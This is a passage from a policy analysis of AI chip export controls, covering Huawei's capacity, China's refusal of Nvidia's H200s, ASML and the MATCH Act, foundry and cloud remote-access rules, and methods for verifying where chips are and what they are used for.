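One cause is a worldwide shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor. Since December 2024 the United States has restricted exports of the more advanced kinds to China. Reuters' sources say that Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy it through grey-market channels, typically at several times the price paid elsewhere. Huawei says its newest chips use its own memory technology, but has not said who makes it or where. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has tested HBM3 and planned to start production in 2026, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, uses HBM3.

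Manufacturing capacity also limits Huawei's share. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors without the most advanced lithography machines, which it cannot buy. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei's production capacity falls short of demand.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that customers have deployed more than 1,000 super-nodes built from the 910C. A full-sized super-node has 384 chips, so if all were full-sized, they would contain about 384,000 chips, or about 300,000 H100 equivalents. The next flagship chip, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, months ahead of schedule, and Huawei says each generation will have roughly twice the computing power of the last.

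Doubling would not be enough to gain share quickly, because the computing power sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. To go from 3.2% of new computing power to 10% in two years, Huawei would have to multiply its output each year by

2.5 × √(10 ÷ 3.2) ≈ 4.4.

Even if Huawei's chips doubled in power every year, it would still need to make 2.2 times as many each year as the year before. That seems unlikely while memory is so scarce.

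A small share can still matter for rules about dangerous models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei rates the 950DT at about half the speed of an H100, so the site would match about 80,000 H100s, or around half a percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks. They might well be slower than that, and DeepSeek intends to use the site to run its models. But if it did train a model there, American law would not require it to report the run.

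### Do controls push buyers towards Huawei?

Jensen Huang argues against tighter export controls on the grounds that if American chips leave China, Chinese chipmakers would get a protected home market. The revenue would pay for better chips, and Chinese developers would write software for them. Huawei would then sell the chips and software together abroad and set the technical standards that other countries adopt. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports that Huang, in remarks for his House interview on 1 December, compared this with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became the world's largest equipment supplier.

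Tracking rules could push buyers who do not want an American server checking on their machines toward Chinese suppliers. Some Chinese commentators also expect compliance to hurt Nvidia. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a Beijing research institute. He says Nvidia's new oversight committee may lead the company to restrict itself and gradually lose its competitive edge.

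The 5G comparison has a weakness. Huawei built its lead in 5G while TSMC was still manufacturing its chips, and the United States had no large maker of mobile network equipment. In AI accelerators, American companies lead and Huawei lacks access to the best factories.

### The H20 dispute

China's reaction to the H20 is the best evidence that tracking proposals cost Nvidia sales. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over suspected backdoors. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts' statements that Nvidia's technology for locating and shutting down chips was mature. The Chip Security Act had been before the House since May.

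The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. The next day, a commentary in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said Nvidia would need to offer convincing proof of security to win back trust. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. So a bill that had not reached a committee vote gave Beijing a public reason to distrust an American chip.

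The backdoor accusation probably wasn't the main reason Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips. The accusation concerned the H20, but in September 2025 the same regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Reuters reported in November that officials had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Chinese officials had wanted to replace American chips for years, and the backdoor accusation helped them do it. Chinese leaders had also reportedly taken offence at Howard Lutnick's remark that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

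The accusation is also weak evidence of how Beijing would react to a location check whose design anyone could inspect, because the regulator was objecting to functions that Nvidia might have hidden. Publishing the design would resolve that objection, though it would not persuade officials who mainly wanted companies to buy Huawei chips.

### Washington's part and Beijing's part

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. In 2024, China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Epoch AI. At that share, the quarter's sales to China would have been about $14 billion.

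The US government is responsible for part of the gap. It bans sales of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, to China. Nvidia asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips there but did not get it, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). Approval to sell the H200, an older chip, came with conditions besides the sales cap and the 25% charge. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists checks on Chinese buyers and testing by an independent laboratory in the United States.

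Chinese officials then blocked most of what Washington had allowed. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could have limited numbers for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, less than a quarter of the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department had licensed by May. Nvidia blamed the Chinese government for restricting the licensed sales in an August filing with the US securities regulator, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

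Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that China had already largely refused to take them.

At the average Hopper price of about $25,000, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, more than the whole shortfall that quarter. Beijing's refusal was therefore enough to explain the shortfall, although Chinese officials might have decided differently about Blackwell. By refusing the chips, China also gave up a 60 to 75% increase in the computing power its companies owned at the end of 2025, since an H200 has about the same rated computing power as an H100.

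This weakens Huang's argument, because China's government protected its home market even when Washington allowed chip sales. His supporters can reply that the H20 ban of April 2025 showed Chinese officials that American supply could be cut off suddenly. That is plausible, but licensing one more chip can't restore their confidence in American supply.

### Supply or preference?

Chinese companies mostly prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. CNA reports that at the end of October a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, against about 250,000 for Huawei's 950DT, which has half the rated computing power. A buyer would therefore pay about 50% more for the same rated computing power from Nvidia. Some of the difference pays for the rest of the server, but much of it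 probably reflects Nvidia's software and the H200's suitability for training. The leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run finished models.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. The order is worth more than $35 billion at list prices, in a Chinese AI chip market that Reuters puts at $50 billion. Chinese officials could block delivery of these cards as well, but the orders are hard to reconcile with forecasts that Chinese chips will soon take over. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate the country's AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports an analysts' forecast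 of that share. If the forecasts come true, Chinese import policy will probably be a bigger reason than buyers' preferences.

There is little evidence that buyers outside China are switching to Chinese chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Huawei Ascend servers, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older Ascend chips to customers in the Gulf and Thailand, but no sale was confirmed. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei was exploring the Malaysian and Egyptian markets as part of a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad. As long as Huawei can't fill its orders at home, each chip it exports leaves one fewer for Chinese developers.

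Nvidia's tighter rules in Southeast Asia are a more direct test. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reports that Nvidia removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers and asked customers not to rent more than half their computing power to Chinese companies, then later made Fleet Intelligence a condition of partnership. No large cloud company is known to have moved to Huawei in response. But the tracking condition is only a month old, and operators of data centres planned in 2026 will be choosing chips for years.

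Limits on remote access are more likely than tracking to send business to Chinese chipmakers. A Malaysian cloud company can install Fleet Intelligence and continue its business, but the November rule takes away the American chips it used to rent to Chinese customers. Those customers may have to get their computing power in China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, or 10 to 14% of the current annual rate. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that other buyers were waiting for the same chips and that the rule would not affect total revenue.

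The shortage gives Washington time to adopt a location check while buyers in other countries have almost no other supplier. If it acts now, those buyers will be used to the check before Huawei has chips to spare. Nvidia's warning will be more credible if Washington waits until Huawei can export in bulk.

### Governing two blocs of vendors

American rules still affect a good deal of Chinese AI development, because Chinese companies train on Nvidia chips they have bought or rented. The rules affect less of this work each time a developer moves a model to Huawei's Ascend chips. If this shift continues, unilateral American controls would eventually cover nearly all large AI projects outside China and almost none inside it. They might still be worth having, since most of the world's computing power is American, but they could not support a global limit.

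That would take an agreement between governments. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for building the ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, because they think the present course is likely to end in human extinction. Governments that think the danger is much smaller might still want an agreement, for instance to avoid an arms race. Barnett and Scher also describe a world in which rivals hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, which they say would be stable only if each side could see much of what the other was doing. They think visibility is probably high now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but say this could change.

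Some ways of checking don't need the chip's designer at all.

| Check | What it reveals | Needs the chip designer? | Needs the host government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres, their cooling equipment and power lines | No | No |
| Electricity records | How much power a site draws over time | No | Usually |
| Site inspection | How many chips a site has, and of what type | No, though serial numbers help | Yes |
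| Counting at the factory | How many chips a plant produces | No, but the factory must cooperate | Yes |
| Timed, signed replies | Roughly where a chip is | Yes | In practice, yes |
| Records of a chip's work | Whether a site trained a large model | Yes | Yes |

Satellite images would almost certainly reveal DeepSeek's planned site. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would need 240 megawatts, about a quarter of the output of a large nuclear reactor. However, power use is a poor measure of computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system drew 3.9 times as much power as Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack while delivering 1.7 times the computing power. Huawei's system therefore needed 2.3 times as much electricity per operation, so an analyst who knew only a building's power supply could misjudge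 its computing power by about that factor. The analyst also couldn't tell from the power supply whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Inspectors could get a better count with a fairly small sample. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing or of the wrong type, an inspector who checked 300 chosen at random would find at least one of them with a probability of

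1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This works only at sites the inspectors know about. To find hidden ones, they would need to know how many chips exist, which means counting them as they leave the factory. Arms control inspectors have done this with missiles. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, checking what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Chips would be harder to count because they are much smaller and far more numerous, but they at least come from only a few factories.

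A rival government has most reason to distrust the checks that depend on the chip's designer. A signed reply from an Ascend chip shows only that the signer had one of Huawei's keys. American officials would have to trust that Huawei had not put the same key in a second chip somewhere else, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about Nvidia. Checking what a chip has been doing is harder still. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later repeat parts of the run and check whether the developer had described it honestly. Each side would have to accept such a function in its own chips and trust that the other side's version worked.

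Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in the 1990s. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing secrets about the weapon. The inspectors had to be sure that the host country had not rigged the equipment, and the host had to be sure that it leaked nothing. The engineers made real progress, but the governments never used the system. For AI, the United States and China could jointly build monitoring devices and attach them to servers or network cables, so that neither had to trust the other's firmware. This would require less cooperation from Nvidia and Huawei, but would still take years of joint work.

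The gap in computing power may be a bigger obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China than the technology. At the end of 2025 the five American hyperscalers owned about 14 times as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies together. Washington would benefit from a freeze at those levels, while Beijing would benefit from equal limits. Japan accepted unequal limits in 1922, when it agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one, but its leaders resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that they would leave the treaty. Chinese negotiators may see little reason to sign anything until Huawei's output has grown, and by then American officials would have lost much of the leverage they now have through Nvidia.

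## Can governments use the concentrated supply chain without depending on one vendor?

Nvidia is one of several concentrated points in the chip supply chain where officials can apply rules. The others include the company that makes the most important chipmaking machines, the factories that use them, and the cloud companies that rent out finished chips. A rule at any of these other points covers Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs, so officials would not have to start again if Nvidia lost its lead.

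| Stage | Companies officials deal with | What those companies can see | Who resists the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone for the most advanced kind; ASML and Japan's Nikon for the kind below | Which factories have the machines, and how well they run | ASML and the Dutch government |
| Chip factories outside China | Mainly TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Who orders chips, how many and how large | Chip designers, and factories that lose orders |
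| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | How much memory each chip designer buys | Memory makers that want to sell to China |
| Cloud | Five hyperscalers and many neoclouds | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Cloud companies, and countries that want data centres |

### ASML

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more. An EUV machine costs well over $150 million. ASML delivers about 50 a year, and its engineers help keep them running.

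In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials spent months urging the Dutch to stop the sale. Reuters reported that the officials gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on the risks when he visited the White House in July 2019. The Dutch did not renew the licence, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

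ASML complied but argued against further restrictions. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said in January 2023 that if China could not buy the machines it would eventually develop its own. Washington wanted the more advanced DUV machines restricted too, and the Dutch government began requiring licences for them in September 2023. Chinese factories bought heavily in the meantime. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024, partly because ASML was filling old orders. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and probably have more than 300 running.

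SMIC uses DUV machines to make Huawei's Ascend chips, exposing the same layer several times to get finer lines than one exposure could print. The extra exposures are expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has 20 critical layers, that each layer needs one EUV exposure or three DUV exposures, and that each exposure has a 1% chance of ruining the chip. The share of good chips would be

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% with EUV, and 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55% with DUV.

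The EUV ban made Chinese AI chips scarcer and more expensive, but it didn't stop China from making them. It has held up much better than the restrictions on Nvidia's chips. A smuggler can put GPUs in unmarked boxes, but an EUV machine fills several cargo planes and needs ASML's help to work. The Dutch government also acted before ASML had delivered any EUV machines to China, so the company had no EUV sales there to protect.

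ASML had a large Chinese business in DUV machines, so the Dutch government also faced the risk of capture. ASML is the largest technology company in Europe, and the government worries about losing it. In March 2024, after ASML hinted that it might expand abroad, the government announced €2.5 billion of spending on the region around the company's headquarters. The spending was unrelated to export controls, but a government this anxious to keep a company will probably be reluctant to restrict its sales.

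### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, which its supporters want Congress to pass as part of the annual defence bill, would set a deadline for allies to adopt restrictions like Washington's. Under the Senate text, as described in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), Washington would negotiate with them first. After 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign machines itself if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm national security. Chinese factories could stock up again in the meantime. At their recent rate of about $500 million a month, they would buy roughly another $4 billion of DUV machines in 240 days.

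The bill would also stop ASML from repairing or updating machines at designated Chinese factories. This is probably the bill's most powerful provision because it applies to machines ASML has already sold. Critics cited by IO+ say Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and copy them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made working chips. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, says the restrictions would speed up Chinese efforts like this. He may be right, but China has already been trying to replace ASML's machines for years.

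The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing in November 2026 that his government was focused on making sure the act did not pass. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his government had already called the act's reach unacceptable between partners. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, and IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk. Chinese decrees adopted this year also threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

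Dutch critics also point out that Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Nvidia's success in Washington makes it harder for American officials to ask ASML to give up its own Chinese sales, so the chip vendor still influences even controls applied further up the supply chain.

### Chip factories

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. American rules barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The order had reportedly come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million such processors. TSMC had the design files and the order, but apparently did not know who the final customer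 was.

Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told factories to stop relying on customers' descriptions of their chips. Under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory must presume that any processor made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption does not apply if BIS has approved the designer, or if the designer is based in a trusted country and lets the factory report on it. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can overcome the presumption by certifying that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

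The factory can estimate this number without asking the customer, by multiplying the area of the chip by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million, so a chip reaches the limit at

30 billion ÷ 91 million ≈ 330 mm².

Earlier guidance treated 50 billion transistors as a warning sign (an H100 has 80 billion), but a customer could order chips just below that figure and pay another company to join several of them. The 2025 rule instead counts every transistor in the finished package.

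BIS put the reporting duty on factories because only a few can make such chips, and they can check a much larger number of designers. Every quarter, the factories report the name of each trusted-country designer that BIS has not yet approved, along with its products and quantities. They don't have to report on the 33 companies that BIS approved at the start, which include Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent and Amazon. So the rule doesn't require TSMC to give officials an independent count of Nvidia's chips, although TSMC could provide one. Memory makers could provide a second check, because each Nvidia B200 uses eight stacks of fast memory.

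The approved list favours established companies, which is the kind of regulation Stigler expected industries to seek. The November 2026 rule increased their advantage by requiring a licence for a factory to export an advanced AI chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has approved them. A young company might reasonably see the list as protection for Nvidia, even if nobody designed it that way.

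TSMC has less reason than Nvidia to resist the factory rules, because its advanced production lines are full and it can easily replace a doubtful Chinese customer. But officials would be at least as reluctant to punish TSMC as they would be to punish Nvidia, since TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Nvidia's rivals. The rules also can't reach SMIC, which now makes most of Huawei's processors.

Governments could impose stricter rules on chip factories than they do now by forbidding TSMC to make large accelerators without an approved security design. That one order would cover Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. These companies would still have to engineer the security features, but none could sell a large accelerator without them.

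### Cloud companies

For several years Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips but appeared free to rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the gap to an October 2023 rule that barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not say whether renting out the chips counted. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its regulations. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large training runs, but it left office without finishing the rule.

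Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China, or from any other country on BIS's D:5 list, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS used the same measure for the limit that the H20 narrowly met. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at about 750.

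At 40% of their peak speed in the number format common in training, 760 H100s would need

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (760 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 33 million seconds, or a little over a year,

to reach the training threshold in the EU's AI Act. That makes the limit fairly tight for one site. BIS adds up data centres that are linked and share work, but a customer that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies might stay under it. Training one large model that way would be difficult. Running finished models would not.

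The licensing duty falls on whoever holds the chips, even if they did not import them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that bought its chips for another purpose needs permission to start renting them to Chinese customers. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign they must resolve before shipping. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, if the supplier reports it.

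A cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, which Nvidia usually doesn't know. But it may not know who owns the customer. Banks have had to check their customers for decades, and some have done it badly. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to American money-laundering charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored over six years. If governments relied on cloud companies to check customers, officials would have to test those checks, and there are far more neoclouds than chip designers.

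The five hyperscalers could object as effectively as Nvidia, and they dislike limits on whom they can rent to. Smaller foreign operators have little influence in Washington, but their governments may defend them, though some may help instead. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access, apparently because it thought it lacked them. The House passed a version in 2024, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that existing law covers everything in the rule. BIS also now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The rule is harder to challenge in court because the 2018 export control law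 exempts BIS's decisions from the usual form of court review.

The rule's origin bears on the capture argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. If so, Nvidia's close relations with the Commerce Department were not enough to prevent the rule, because other departments could act. Much the same may be true of the Megaspeed inquiry. The *New York Times* found no evidence that Nvidia had influenced its outcome, and the Justice Department is still running a criminal investigation, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*.

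### Relying less on Nvidia's word

None of these stages can replace the vendor when a rule needs a function inside the chip. But governments can reduce that dependence, and chipmakers have already agreed on some of the parts needed to do so.

| Standard | What it provides | Who uses or backs it |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM | A common format in which a device proves its identity and reports its firmware | Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the H100; other makers of server components |
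| TDISP | A protected connection between a server's processor and an accelerator | Nvidia's Blackwell; recent AMD and Intel server processors |
| Caliptra | An open design for the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware | AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it |
| OpenTitan | An open design for a whole security chip | Google and its partners, in some Chromebooks |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Outside reviews of a device's firmware | Microsoft and Google helped to launch it |

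A common format lets one inspector's software query chips from different vendors. Nvidia also publishes code that a government, like any customer, could use to check a GPU's signed answer without sending it to Nvidia's server. The government would still need Nvidia's list of expected fingerprints and have to trust Nvidia with the keys. Caliptra goes a little further by allowing firmware to carry two signatures, the vendor's and the owner's. A regulator could in principle hold a similar second key, though many buyers abroad would refuse such chips. A flaw in an open design affects every company that uses it, but more people can look for flaws.

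Outside auditors are useful only if the company they audit can't choose or punish them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Under the S.A.F.E. scheme, a chip vendor arranges and pays for its own review. BIS could instead collect a fee from each vendor and pick the reviewers itself.

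Governments also need staff who can evaluate auditors' reports. Fifty chip-security engineers at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, so BIS would need special authority to hire them at that salary. Congress had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995.

A law can also set the result it wants and let companies choose the method, as the Chip Security Act largely does. Officials then don't need to know how Nvidia would build a location check, only how to tell whether it works. They could buy some chips, move them secretly to other countries and see how many the vendor's system noticed. If the law required 95% detection, a system that only just missed the mark would catch 59 chips out of 59 with a probability of about

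0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 5%.

59 detections in a row would be good evidence of compliance, and the chips would cost about $2 million. The tests have to be secret. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software recognised the tests and reduced emissions only while they were running.

### Competition law

Competition authorities could weaken Nvidia's position directly, and several are looking into the company. The US Justice Department's inquiry began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump, though it may not lead to any action. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that officials have asked about Nvidia's investments, its sales practices, whether it has pressured customers, and its acquisitions, including the $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

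French officials raided Nvidia's local offices in 2023, and the country's competition authority said in July 2026 that its investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). French law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide sales. The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai in December 2024. It has asked about Nvidia's sales practices but does not appear to have opened a formal case.

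China's case against Nvidia conflicts with American export controls. China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American rules later stopped Nvidia from selling them its best chips. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and in September 2025 announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. It has apparently not published a final decision, which leaves Beijing with a threat it can use in trade talks.

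More competition could make AI chips easier to control. If the authorities stopped Nvidia from penalising customers who also buy from rivals, more buyers would learn to use other chips. Officials could then punish Nvidia without cutting off the whole industry's chip supply, and check its technical claims against its rivals'. Competition would also reduce the profits that pay for lobbying.

It could also remove the controls that Nvidia now applies on its own initiative. Nvidia banned Megaspeed without a court order and makes foreign cloud companies install its software if they want its chips. Competition authorities often object when a dominant company refuses to supply a customer, or supplies it only if it uses another of the company's products. A foreign cloud company that lost its supply could complain that Nvidia was abusing its position, and might sometimes be right. Rivals that agreed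 not to sell to a suspicious buyer could also be accused of running a boycott.

A legal duty would remove much of the antitrust risk, because a company that cuts off a buyer on a government's orders has a far better defence than one that decides alone. Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act also provides a defence for some voluntary agreements that the government supervises. Officials who want both competition and control could therefore write the security duty first and apply it to every vendor.

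Governments probably have time to use the concentrated supply chain without depending on one vendor, since an antitrust case can take a decade. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and the company broke up in 1984. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips about once a year, and Google's and Amazon's chips will probably change the market before any court does.
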